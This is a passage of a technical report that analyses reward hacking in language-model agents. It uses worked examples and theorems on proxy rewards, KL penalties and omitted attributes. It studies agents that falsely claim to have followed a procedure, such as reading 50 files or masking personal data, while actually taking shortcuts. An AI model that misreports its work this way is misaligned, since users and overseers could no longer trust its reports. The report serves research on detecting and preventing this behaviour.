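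The original theorem requires only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. If they do, a function that gives equal value to any two policies with different visit counts gives equal value to them all, so the path from *R*₁ to −*R*₁ has to pass through a trivial function. The careful and candid pair is safe because reward and utility are equivalent there, not because of Theorem 2, since the visit counts of two policies always lie on one line. The same case contradicts Skalse and colleagues' Corollary 3, which states that a non-trivial simplification exists for any finite set of at least two policies with different values. With exactly two policies, removing the only difference in value leaves a constant reward.

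Even with the correction, Theorem 2 shows only that *some* safe reward exists, and that reward may depend on more than the text. For the four policies in the table, a reward of 1 for claiming *and* complying, and 0 otherwise, is unhackable, but computing it requires the tool-call log. No non-trivial text-only reward is unhackable for these policies, because rewarding the claim favours the shortcut policy over the quiet one, and rewarding its absence favours the candid policy over the careful one.

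Two rewards that are unhackable on a finite set of policies can also become hackable once the agent randomises. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a user wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and values each room at 1, while the proxy reward counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot always cleans the same rooms, no change that raises the proxy reward lowers the true reward. But if it cleans the attic and bedroom in 60% of runs and nothing in the rest, its proxy and true rewards both average 1.2. Always cleaning the attic and kitchen gives a lower proxy reward, 1, but a higher true reward, 2.

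### Whether training limits the policies enough

Reward training does not normally confine an agent to a set like the careful and candid pair. Even restricting the agent to policies with close to the maximum reward would not rule out cases where a higher reward lowers utility. Skalse and colleagues show that the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the maximum reward still contains an open set. Suppose an agent always opens the files one at a time and says so in 99% of its runs. Its reward is 0.99 and its utility is 1. Switching to the shortcut policy raises the reward by 0.01 and lowers utility to 0. The same theorem covers nearly deterministic policies.

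A penalty for departing from the reference model doesn't rule out harmful changes either. The reference model complies without saying so in 10% of its runs, so even a slight change can replace some of those runs with ones that falsely claim compliance. But the penalty can limit the damage. If it keeps training from moving more than 5% of the probability between outcomes, utility on this scale can fall by at most 0.05.

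Theorem 2 gives a safe reward for a set of policies that is fixed in advance, but the developer's choice of reward influences which versions of the model training produces. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance about a training run, even though the run produces only finitely many versions.

Restrictions in the surrounding software are more direct, but they have to remove the right policies. Without the batch tool, the agent has one less way to break the instruction, but it can still skip files and claim to have read them. In Shin's privacy task, agents had to scan for personal data and mask it before analysing it. They had no batch tool, and they skipped the masking in 96% of sessions.

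Blocking the claim itself until the agent has made 50 single reads removes the shortcut policy and leaves the other three. If the agent can mix them, the reward is still hackable, because moving from the quiet policy to an even mix of careful and candid raises the reward from 0 to 0.5 and lowers utility from 1 to 0.5. But only the careful policy earns the full reward. Hackability is therefore a poor guide to which policy complete optimisation would reach, although it does mean that the user may lose utility along the way.

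### Which direction training takes and how much the user loses

Even if a harmful change exists, training won't necessarily make it. The table below shows three changes to the reference model that each raise the expected reward by the same amount. The four middle columns give shares of all runs.

| Change | Claims and complies | Claims falsely | Complies quietly | Neither | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
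| None | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| More compliance, honestly claimed | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Same actions, more claims | 35% | 25% | 5% | 35% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| False claims replace quiet compliance | 30% | 30% | 0% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

All three are consistent with the theorem, and the reward does not distinguish between them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their definition, which treats both directions of a reversal alike. A policy with low reward and high utility may be so complex that training would never find it, and then it matters little in practice that another policy earns more reward. They worry more when such a policy is simple, because an agent could learn it early, which could lead developers to trust the reward. Quiet compliance is simple enough to be a plausible example.

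Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy reward lowers the true reward in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward and blended the two to make proxies at different distances from it. They then optimised each proxy increasingly strongly. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward fell below a level it had reached under weaker optimisation. Most experiments showed no such drop, even though, by Theorem 1, nearly all such pairs are hackable. The percentage depends on how they sampled environments and rewards, and it can't be carried over to language-model agents.

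Karwowski and colleagues measure the distance between two rewards as an angle, after removing the parts that do not affect how the rewards rank policies. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank policies identically. They report that optimising the proxy almost always raises the true reward at first when the angle is below 90 degrees. In the 50-file example, the vectors *r* and *u* are exactly 90 degrees apart, so the angle gives no reason to expect even an initial benefit.

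Hackability also doesn't depend on the size of the loss. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a reversal only if the true reward changes by more than some threshold ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a stricter test for models of the environment, which requires both sides of the disagreement to exceed ε. If ε were 0.01 or more, that test applied to rewards would miss the agent that gives up all its utility for an extra 0.01 of reward. A threshold on utility alone would catch it.

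Later work often addresses the narrower question of whether optimisation leaves the user worse off than the reference model did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves an unhackability result for a set of just two policies, the optimised one and the reference. This result does not cover other policies that training might pass through or reach if it continued.

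*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference model. The proxy must correlate with the true reward across the reference model's behaviour, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference model's. In the 50-file example, the correlation between claiming and complying is about 0.41 and the reference model's utility is 0.4. An agent that always claims compliance would therefore count as hacking if it complied in fewer than 40% of runs, even if many better policies earned the same reward.

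With this definition, *Correlated Proxies* proves that a suitable penalty on changes in visit counts can guarantee that the true reward improves. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the policy against the worst reward function that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. For the agent with 50 files, the visit counts have to include the file reads and batch calls, because a penalty on changes in the final message alone would not penalize a switch from the careful policy to the shortcut.

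## Which of the equally rewarded policies training selects

Every policy that always claims compliance earns the full text-only reward, so something else must determine which one training produces. This could be a small extra term in the reward, the penalty for departing from the reference model, or the way the algorithm updates the model's weights.

### Why a small change in reward can move the optimum a long way

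*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how the optimal policy depends on the reward. In Xu's framework, the agent receives a reward after each step, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Let *Q*\*(*s*, *k*) be the total discounted reward for taking step *k* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on. An optimal policy may take any step with the highest *Q*\* in the current state, so there are many optimal policies when steps tie for the highest value.

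If no reward changes by more than δ, no value in *Q*\* changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). The set of best steps can still change abruptly. When two steps tie, the slightest change in reward can make one of them strictly worse, though a step that leads by a clear margin stays best after a small change.

To prove this, Xu raises *Q*\* for one of the tied steps by ε, leaves the others unchanged, and solves for a reward function that has exactly these values. The new reward differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ)ε, which can be made as small as we like, yet only one best step remains. An agent that had chosen evenly among *m* tied steps now always takes that step.

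If we treat the choice of procedure for the 50 files as a single step, deducting 0.001 from the reward of every run with single reads makes the shortcut policy the only optimum, and adding 0.001 makes the careful policy the only optimum. An agent that had picked each procedure half the time would go from 50% compliance to 0% with the deduction or 100% with the addition.

Xu also reports an experiment on a 72-billion-parameter model trained with three reward models. Slightly modifying one of them shifted the trained model's scores on several safety and human-value benchmarks. Xu calls this strong evidence for the theory, but the experiment compares single training runs, and Xu notes elsewhere that results commonly vary from run to run. The training also penalized departures from the reference model. As shown below, such a penalty removes the jump in the optimum, although the optimum can still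 change steeply.

Xu proves that a bonus for randomness also removes the jump. If the objective includes α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, there is only one optimal policy. It takes each step with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/α), where *Q* now includes future bonuses. A reward change of at most δ then changes the probability of any step in a given state by at most δ/(2α(1 − γ)). This bound is weak when α is small. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, it is 5, which rules nothing out, because a probability can't change by more than 1.

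An entropy bonus also favours one procedure over the other. The agent can open 50 files one at a time in 50! different orders, about 3 × 10⁶⁴, so a bonus for spreading probability over whole runs would strongly favour single reads if there were only one way to make the batch call.

### What follows from a missing reward component

Xu also has a result on incomplete rewards, which is close to the problem of the text-only reward. Write the true reward as *R*_true = *R*_train + *R*_missing, and let π be any policy that maximises *R*_train. Xu proves that π is strictly suboptimal for *R*_true if there are a state *s* and a step *k* that meet three conditions:

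- *Optimality:* *k* is among the best steps in *s* under *R*_train.
- *Positive advantage:* taking *k* in *s* and then following π earns more of the missing reward than following π from *s* onwards.
- *Reachability:* π reaches *s* with positive probability.

The proof uses the fact that, for a fixed policy, the values under the two reward components add up. Following π from *s* has value *V*_train + *V*_missing, while taking *k* first has value *Q*_train + *Q*_missing. By optimality, *Q*_train equals *V*_train, so the difference is *Q*_missing − *V*_missing, which is positive by assumption. The agent would therefore do better to take *k* whenever it reaches *s*, which it sometimes does because *s* is reachable.

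Much of the proposition follows directly from the positive-advantage condition. Together with optimality, the condition already implies that the policy passes up something the user wants, even though it could get it without losing training reward. But Xu applies the condition to one policy at a time, which avoids the problem with Shin's A3. The careful policy fails the condition because no step improves on it for this user, so the proposition doesn't apply to it.

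The condition is also harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the agent opens the first file individually and then returns to the shortcut policy. It makes the batch call, and the user gains nothing. An individual read would complete the procedure only after 49 others, and the shortcut policy never reaches that state. Xu's proposition therefore doesn't cover the shortcut policy unless the user gives credit for each file read individually or the choice of procedure counts as one step. The repaired version of Shin's result doesn't have this limitation because it replaces the whole sequence of actions at once.

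Neither proposition explains why training would lead to the shortcut. Xu describes an agent that ignores unrewarded instructions as "perfectly rational in choosing the path of least resistance", but *R*_train, as Xu defines it, doesn't include resistance. Shin's proof has the same gap where it appeals to least effort.

### The optimum with a penalty for departing from the reference model

Xu notes that the usual penalty breaks ties in favour of the optimal policy closest to the reference model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out which policy that is when the reward is 0 or 1. His argument also applies to agents if each output is a whole run, made up of a message *y* and actions *a*.

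Let π₀ be the reference model, and let β > 0 set the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

*J*(π) = E[*R*(*y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E is the average over runs of π and KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y*, *a*) log(π(*y*, *a*)/π₀(*y*, *a*)). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Now define a policy that multiplies the probability of each run by a factor that depends on its reward:

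π\*(*y*, *a*) = π₀(*y*, *a*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms of this definition and substituting for log π₀ in the objective gives

*J*(π) = β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is largest only when π = π\*, so the optimum is unique. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

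The factor exp(*R*(*y*)/β) depends only on the message, so it is the same for all runs that end with that message. Dividing by the total probability of the message leaves

π\*(*a* | *y*) = π₀(*a* | *y*).

Training changes how often the agent sends each message but not what the agent does in the runs that end with that message, because changing those actions would increase the penalty without increasing the reward.

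Dymetman then lets β shrink towards zero, and the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, the reference model restricted to outputs that earn the reward. For the 50 files, the filtered model always claims compliance and complies in 60% of runs, the same rate as the reference model when it made the claim. At β = 0 exactly, every policy that always makes the claim is again optimal.

The formula also limits how far a text-only reward can move compliance. The overall rate is a weighted average of the reference model's rates for the different messages, and training changes only the weights. In the example, those rates are 60% with the claim and 20% without it, so no text-only reward can take compliance above 60% or below 20%, and training can't produce the shortcut policy. If a model trained this way never complied, as in Shin's 60 runs with the default wording, the cause would have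 to be the reference model, some other pressure on the model's actions, or a failure of the formula's conditions.

One of the three conditions is that the penalty must cover the whole run, including the tool calls, or equally rewarded policies tie again. An undiscounted penalty summed over every token the agent writes is enough, because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the run. Xu's version discounts later steps, so it only approximates a penalty on the whole run.

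The environment must also be deterministic, so that the agent controls which run occurs. Suppose the reference model chooses each procedure half the time. After single reads, a random error prevents the claim in half the runs, and the agent makes it in the other half. After a batch call there are no errors, and the agent chooses to make the claim half the time. Half of all claims are true. Training with β = 0.5 can increase claims after a batch call but can't prevent the errors after single reads, so it favours the batch call, and the share of true claims falls to 26.9%.

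Finally, optimisation must be exact, which is the least realistic of the three conditions.

### The 50 files after training

With the original reference model, a reward of 1 for the claim and β = 0.5, the reward multiplies the weight of every run with the claim by e² ≈ 7.39, so *Z* = 0.5 × 7.39 + 0.5 ≈ 4.19. (The 50-file calculations here are this report's own and start from the same invented shares as before.) The share of runs with the claim rises to 0.5 × 7.39/4.19, or 88.1%. Compliance is then 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.881, or 55.2%.

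The table also shows the results when each run with single reads receives a penalty of 0.5, with and without the reward for claims. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Training objective, with β = 0.5 | Claims | Complies | Claims falsely | Compliance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 50.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 points |
| Reward for claims | 88.1% | 55.2% | 35.2% | 32.8 points |
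| Cost of single reads | 41.5% | 19.7% | 26.8% | 21.8 points |
| Reward for claims and cost of single reads | 84.0% | 31.2% | 54.1% | 52.8 points |

With the text-only reward alone, the user gains but the compliance gap more than triples. As in the example with three kinds of environment, this happens because the reference model complies more often when it makes the claim. If it had complied in 20% of runs with the claim and 60% of runs without it, the same reward would have lowered compliance.

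The gain also depends on the user valuing only the procedure. False claims rise by 15.2 percentage points, exactly as much as compliance does. A user who thinks a false claim does as much harm as compliance does good would be no better off, and one who minds false claims more would be worse off.

### What a cost on the actions adds

The cost changes the direction in which compliance moves. At β = 0.5, it multiplies the weight of every compliant run by e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. Without any reward for claims, this reduces compliance from 40% to 19.7%. Adding the text-only reward raises it to 31.2%. Compliance ends below 40% here because of the cost on actions, not because the reward doesn't depend on them. With the reward for claims, compliance falls below 40% only if the cost exceeds about 0.31.

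The reward's blindness still matters, because a reward on the text alone doesn't directly counteract the cost. If the developer used the tool-call log to reward only true claims and kept the cost at 0.5, compliance would be 58.7% and the gap 11.2 points. In this example, the gap is large only when false claims are rewarded and have a lower cost than true ones.

How much a given cost matters depends on the strength of the penalty. If *c* is the cost of single reads, the share of claims that are true is

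0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 exp(*c*/β)).

Reducing the reward for true claims by 0.005 hardly matters at β = 0.5, where 59.8% of claims are true, but at β = 0.001 it leaves only 1.0% true. The optimum no longer jumps, but with a small β it changes steeply enough to look like one of Xu's cliffs. Xu's experiment started with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, although the effect of a coefficient also depends on the scale of the rewards.

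Several ordinary features of training can act as such a penalty. One is a length penalty, which Xu discusses as a deliberate way to break ties between equally accurate answers. In an example Xu takes from Aggarwal and Welleck, a model loses 0.0003 of reward for every token by which its reasoning misses a target length. If a developer applied this rate to tool calls and set the target to the length of the shortcut run, 49 extra calls of 34 tokens each would lower the reward by about 0.5. If the target were the length of the careful run, the rule would penalise the shortcut instead.

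Limits on time or length can have a similar effect without any explicit penalty. A run cut off before its final message can't earn a reward for that message. If this happened to half the careful runs, the careful policy would lose half its expected reward. Xu capped each response at 4,096 tokens, and 50 tool calls of 82 tokens each would use that up.

Discounting makes later rewards worth less. With γ = 0.99 for each tool call, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99 after a single batch call and about 0.61 after 50 reads. Xu assumes γ < 1 throughout, so the careful and shortcut policies don't tie in that framework when the reward comes with the final message. Xu's claim that short and long reasoning are equally good under a reward for accuracy alone has the same problem, though both ties hold if γ = 1.

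### When training does not reach the optimum

Even with the right penalty and no separate penalty on actions, a language model may not reach π\*. Dymetman points out that the model may be unable to represent π\*, and that training may fail to find it even if the model can represent it. He illustrates the first problem with sequences of three symbols, each drawn from a set of three, which earn a reward if the first and last match. His trained model chooses each symbol based only on the one before, so it can't reproduce the filtered model. At β = 0.1 it puts 97% of its probability on one of the nine rewarded sequences, although a model with the same restriction could have come much closer to the filtered model.

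An agent might similarly settle on the rewarded runs it can produce most reliably. One batch call is arguably easier to get right than 50 reads in a row, which would favour the shortcut. This is a conjecture, and Dymetman calls his broader argument about concentration a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

The penalty gives little protection here if β is small. *ARMOR* (2026) observes that the penalty discourages outputs the reference model would rarely produce but doesn't discourage dropping valid ones, so a model can collapse onto a few "shortcut" modes with little increase in the penalty. For the 50 files, going from the filtered model to the shortcut policy increases the penalty by β log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92β. At β = 0.001, that is less than a thousandth of the reward for a single claim.

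Some developers drop the penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu analyse this case in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using a model with a separate adjustable parameter for each outcome. If outcomes *i* and *j* have probabilities *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ, gradient ascent on the expected reward changes log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) at the rate *p*ᵢ*A*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*A*ⱼ, where *A* is an outcome's reward minus the current average. When two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the ratio of the more likely one's probability to the other's therefore grows.

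The reference model starts with true claims in 30% of runs and false claims in 20%, and training widens that lead. Solving the equation for all four outcomes shows that by the time the agent makes the claim in 99% of runs, about 91% of its claims are true. If the two starting shares were swapped, only about 9% would be. Training therefore favours whichever of the two equally rewarded habits was already more common. Sinha and colleagues describe this divergence as exponential, but here it slows as the share of runs containing the claim approaches 100%, because the average reward approaches 1 and *A* approaches zero.

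A real language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each outcome. Its runs share the same weights, so an update that makes one run more likely affects others too. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, express this with a vector *U*ᵢ, the gradient of the log-probability of run *i* with respect to the weights. An update on run *j* with learning rate η and reward signal *A*ⱼ changes the log-probability of run *i* by approximately

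η *A*ⱼ (*U*ᵢ · *U*ⱼ).

On mathematics problems, they found that solutions using the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions using different methods.

This coupling can break the equality π\*(*a* | *y*) = π₀(*a* | *y*), under which all runs with the same message gain by the same factor. If the agent also trains on tasks where a batch call is sensible and earns a higher reward, those updates could make batch calls more likely for the 50 files too, even though the reward there doesn't favour them. Many demonstrations of careful reading on other tasks could have the opposite effect.

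Huang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and length of training, several common algorithms concentrate almost all probability on a single strategy, meaning a group of runs that respond alike to updates. In their experiments, accuracy eventually collapsed even in training runs with a penalty for departing from the reference model. They attribute the penalty's failure to reward differences that are large relative to β. That explanation does not apply to the careful and shortcut policies while they are tied, because they earn the same reward until some deduction separates them. The theorem also does not determine which strategy wins, so for the 50 files it could be either procedure.

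## Rewards that omit something the user values when resources are limited

The careful and shortcut policies earn the same text-only reward if opening the files doesn't make the message worse. If a limit on run length forces the agent to do less work on the message in order to open the files, the shortcut can earn more. Two models, one from AI research and one from economics, describe what the user loses when a rewarded task and an unrewarded one compete for the same resources.

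### Fifty units of effort

Suppose an agent has 50 units of effort, such as blocks of tokens, to divide between writing the message (*m*) and reading the files (*r*). The reward is *R* = √*m*, so each extra unit of writing adds less reward than the one before. The user values both the message and the reading, but cares more about the reading, so the value to the user is *U* = √*m* + 2√*r*.

| Division of effort | *m* | *r* | Reward | Utility |
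|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward | 50 | 0 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Even split | 25 | 25 | 5.00 | 15.00 |
| Best for the user | 10 | 40 | 3.16 | 15.81 |

The user does best when one more unit of effort would add the same utility in either use, so 1/(2√*m*) = 1/√*r*, or *r* = 4*m*. Moving from that division to the one that maximises the reward more than doubles *R* and cuts *U* by more than half.

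This result depends on the shared budget, which leaves only one policy that maximises *R*. If the agent had 50 units for the message and a separate 50 for the files, maximising *R* would still require *m* = 50, but *r* could be anything from 0 to 50 and *U* anything from 7.07 to 21.21. Policies with different *r* would again tie on *R*, and a small cost on actions could decide between them.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

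Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. They describe the state of the world, *s*, by *L* numbers called attributes, all of which the user values. The reward covers only *J* of them, with *J* < *L*. Their main theorem uses five assumptions:

- **Utility:** *U* is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- **Resources:** a state is affordable if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is continuous and also rises with every attribute. Each attribute *i* has a lower bound *b*ᵢ.
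- **Reward:** the reward is continuous, rises with each of the *J* attributes it covers and ignores the rest.
- **Optimisation:** the agent moves through feasible states until the reward approaches its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if there is no such value.
- **Compactness:** for every number *u*, the states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* form a closed and bounded set. Pushing any attribute far enough up or down therefore makes the state either unaffordable or worth less than *u*, whatever happens to the other attributes.

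For any utility level *u*, however low, any reward of this kind and any omitted attribute *k*, the theorem gives a threshold *B*. If *b*ₖ is below *B*, optimising the reward eventually brings utility down to *u* or lower. If the reward only approaches its limit from time to time, utility keeps returning to that level but need not stay there.

The proof, in the supplement *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), is an exchange argument. It holds the lower bounds of every attribute except *k* fixed. If no state within those bounds and the resource limit has utility of at least *u*, the conclusion is immediate. Otherwise, by compactness, some state *s*\* has the highest reward among the states that do. Reducing attribute *k* slightly from its level in *s*\* frees resources, because *C* rises with every attribute, and the agent can use them to increase a rewarded attribute. The new state has a higher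 reward than *s*\*, and it is feasible if *b*ₖ is low enough to allow the reduction. Since no state with utility of at least *u* has a higher reward than *s*\*, utility must be below *u* once the agent's reward exceeds the reward at *s*\*.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also claim the converse, that if compactness fails, some incomplete reward avoids this outcome. Their proof of the converse has a gap. It uses a theorem to extend a reward from a few states to all of them, but the theorem guarantees only that the extended reward is continuous, not that it still rises with each attribute. The half of the proof that predicts harm does not use this step.

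A simpler theorem in the same paper does not require compactness or a low bound. If optimisation settles at one state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there, because otherwise the same exchange would raise the reward. In the effort example, that minimum is *r* = 0.

### What "arbitrarily low" requires

In their introduction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that optimising any fixed incomplete reward eventually leaves the user arbitrarily worse off. This omits the condition on *b*ₖ. Once the lower bounds are fixed, utility cannot fall below its value with every attribute at its minimum. "Arbitrarily low" therefore describes a series of problems with lower and lower bounds, and the loss in each problem is limited.

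The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, *x* and *y*, in which 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Utility is *x* + *y* and the reward is *x*. The best state within this limit has a utility of 6.64. Neth sets the lower bound of *y* at 0, and the other rows of the table show the results when that bound is lower.

| Lower bound of *y* | Highest reward | Utility at that reward |
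|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

A user who starts at *x* = *y* = 2 has a utility of 4. Full optimisation raises that utility slightly if the bound is 0, but if the bound is −100, the user loses about 100 units of utility for a 0.07 rise in the reward.

Neth also points out that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower bound. If utility can't fall below some level, the set of feasible states worth at least that much includes every feasible state, even those with attributes as low as we like, so it is unbounded and therefore not compact. He considers the condition too restrictive, because optimising an incomplete reward can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. The 50-file example from earlier sections is such a case, since its utility runs from 0 to 1.

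Even Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration doesn't satisfy their assumptions, although they say it does. A recommender system has four attributes, including advertising revenue and content diversity. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. But a square rises with an attribute only when the attribute is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Maximising a reward on two attributes sets each of those to 7.07 and the other two to 0. The user gets a utility of 14.14 out of a possible 20, a loss of 29%, and lowering the attributes' lower bounds further doesn't change this. The effort example has the same structure, with √*m* and √*r* as the attributes.

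### An agent's procedure as an omitted attribute

The model can be applied to an agent that has limited tokens or time and is rewarded for the quality of its messages but not for carefully following the procedure. Such a reward can actively discourage following the procedure, because doing so uses tokens or time that could go toward improving the messages.

The prediction of unlimited harm fits less well. An agent can't read fewer than zero files, so the loss stops at *r* = 0. The theorem also requires each further reduction in the omitted attribute to make room for more of the rewarded one, so a severe loss isn't enough. For example, an agent that skips the step that masks personal data can do far more damage than one that reads no files, but skipping the step saves tokens only once. Exposing more data after that doesn't free any more tokens for improving the report.

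The model also assumes that reading only uses up resources, but reading can make a better message possible. If the message has to list the errors in the files, an agent that reads nothing has little to write. If message quality were √min(*m*, *r*), effort on the message would help only up to the amount of reading, and the reward would be highest at the even split, where utility is 15. The model also doesn't cover the all-or-nothing reward for claiming compliance, under which an agent that has room for the claim after 50 reads gains nothing by skipping them.

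Neth proposes a condition, Actual Balance, that suits agents better. It requires that some omitted attribute start above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the starting state. If the condition holds and optimisation settles at a state, the simpler theorem implies that the user ends up worse off. The condition allows utility to have a floor and depends only on how the user ranks states. It holds for an agent that starts from the even split, because utility is 15 there and at most 7.07 without any reading. It fails for a wasteful agent that starts with 4 units on each task and leaves the rest unused, because its utility would rise from 6 to 7.07.

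### Paying for the task that can be measured

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

Let *t*₁ be a worker's effort on a measured task and *t*₂ the effort on an unmeasured one. The worker's personal cost is *c*(*t*₁, *t*₂), with partial derivatives *c*₁ and *c*₂. If the employer pays α per unit of measured effort, the worker increases *t*₁ until *c*₁ = α and *t*₂ until *c*₂ = 0. The worker puts effort into the unmeasured task only because they are willing to do some of it without extra pay.

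Suppose a higher α raises *t*₁ by a small amount Δ. For *c*₂ to stay at zero, *t*₂ must change by −(*c*₁₂/*c*₂₂)Δ. Because *c*₂₂ is positive, the sign of *c*₁₂ determines what happens:

- If *c*₁₂ > 0, the tasks are substitutes. Effort on one makes effort on the other more costly, and pay for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one.
- If *c*₁₂ = 0, the unmeasured task is unaffected.
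- If *c*₁₂ < 0, the tasks are complements, and pay for one increases effort on both.

Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. If measurement is exact, the best rate of pay is

α = *B*₁ − *B*₂*c*₁₂/*c*₂₂.

The second term is the value of the unmeasured effort that the employer loses for each extra unit of measured effort. When the two kinds of effort are substitutes, the employer should therefore pay less for measured work than it is worth, and possibly nothing. If the worker dislikes risk, the best incentive is weaker still when measurement is noisy.

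In the extreme case, the worker's cost depends only on total effort, *t*₁ + *t*₂. Any positive α then moves all effort to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, in this case, a fixed wage is best if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. Their example is a home contractor who could earn a bonus for finishing on time but whose attention to detail is hard to measure. The proof assumes that the contractor willingly supplies some total effort without a bonus and follows the customer's instructions on how to divide it, because the contractor is indifferent to the division. An agent that supplied its 50 units without a bonus and followed the user's instructions could divide them 10 to 40 and give the user 15.81.

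For a language model, the counterpart of a fixed wage is a constant reward, which creates no pressure to change the reference model during training. That helps only if the reference model already follows the user's procedure. If it already makes the batch call, a constant reward won't correct that habit or improve the message.

Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two other remedies. An employer can forbid activities that compete with the work, much as a developer could withhold the batch tool. An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the first worker don't draw effort away from the other tasks. Similarly, a developer might have one agent read the files and another write the report, and apply the text-only reward to the writer alone.

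### Shin's claim about selective compliance

The models Shin tested complied at rates that varied by type of task, from 0% for reading files to 97% for recording reasons. Shin calls this the "precise prediction" of the multitask theory, in which "equilibrium effort concentrates on the measurable tasks".

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, however, the equilibrium includes the employer's choice of contract. An employer who foresees effort shifting to the measured task weakens the incentive, and in the fixed-wage case this prevents the shift altogether. Effort concentrates on the measured task when the employer sets the incentive too high. Shin's claim must therefore be that developers chose a poor contract.

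The comparison across task types is also the wrong test of the theory, because the models did the tasks in separate sessions. Reading files in one session did not compete for effort with recording reasons in another. The theory applies more naturally within a session, where a long procedure might leave less room for a good answer. But Shin did not vary the budget or the reward, or estimate whether the tasks are substitutes. Shin also had no direct measure of which procedures the models' training had rewarded, and inferred them from what raters would probably like.

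Another of Shin's results doesn't fit well with an explanation based on saving effort. When the user mentioned a deadline the next day, compliance on the file-reading task rose in all six models and reached 100% in three, even though time pressure should make a batch call more attractive. However, the deadline didn't actually limit the agent, and may simply have signalled that the task mattered.

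Selective compliance is therefore consistent with the multitask model but weak evidence for it. A better test would be to train agents on the same task with different weights on message quality and different token limits. If the tasks compete for effort, compliance should fall as the weight rises, and fall less when the token limit is higher.

### Limiting impact and updating the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two ways to make an incomplete reward useful. In the first, the agent must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. The designer rewards the other attributes according to their value to the user when the omitted ones stay at those levels, so any rise in the reward is an equal rise in utility. For example, if an agent starts with *m* = 15, *r* = 25 and 10 spare units, keeping *r* at 25 and putting the spare units into the message raises utility from 13.87 to 15.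 An agent that starts with *r* = 0 cannot read anything under this rule.

The designer doesn't need to know what the omitted attributes are worth in general, but something has to keep them constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when the attributes are numerous and unknown. It is easier for the 50 files, because software can count the reads.

The other remedy is to update the reward at regular intervals. Updates alone don't guarantee a better result than switching the agent off immediately, because the agent might give up a lot of reading for a tiny improvement in the message. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which reduces an omitted attribute only when that helps a rewarded one. The designer rewards the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the utility gained per unit of resources. Near the current state, any increase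 in this reward also increases utility.

At the even split, the sensitivity is 0.1 for the message and 0.2 for reading, so the designer should reward reading. When the agent uses its whole budget, a text-only reward helps only while *m* is below 10. At *m* = 10 and *r* = 40, both sensitivities are 0.158, so the user can gain no more. With more attributes, this method can stop short of the user's optimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the remedies reaches the optimum if the designer repeatedly rewards the most and least sensitive attributes while the agent holds the others constant. In the effort example, that means rewarding both the message and the reading.

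Updating works only if the designer knows the current sensitivities and reviews the agent before it moves too far, and the agent doesn't obstruct the changes. Neth objects that designers use incomplete rewards because they can't measure everything that matters. This objection is weaker for file reads, since the tool-call log records them and a rough estimate of their value may be enough. For example, a designer who wrongly valued reading and writing equally, with *R* = √*m* + √*r*, would get the even split and 95% of the highest possible utility.

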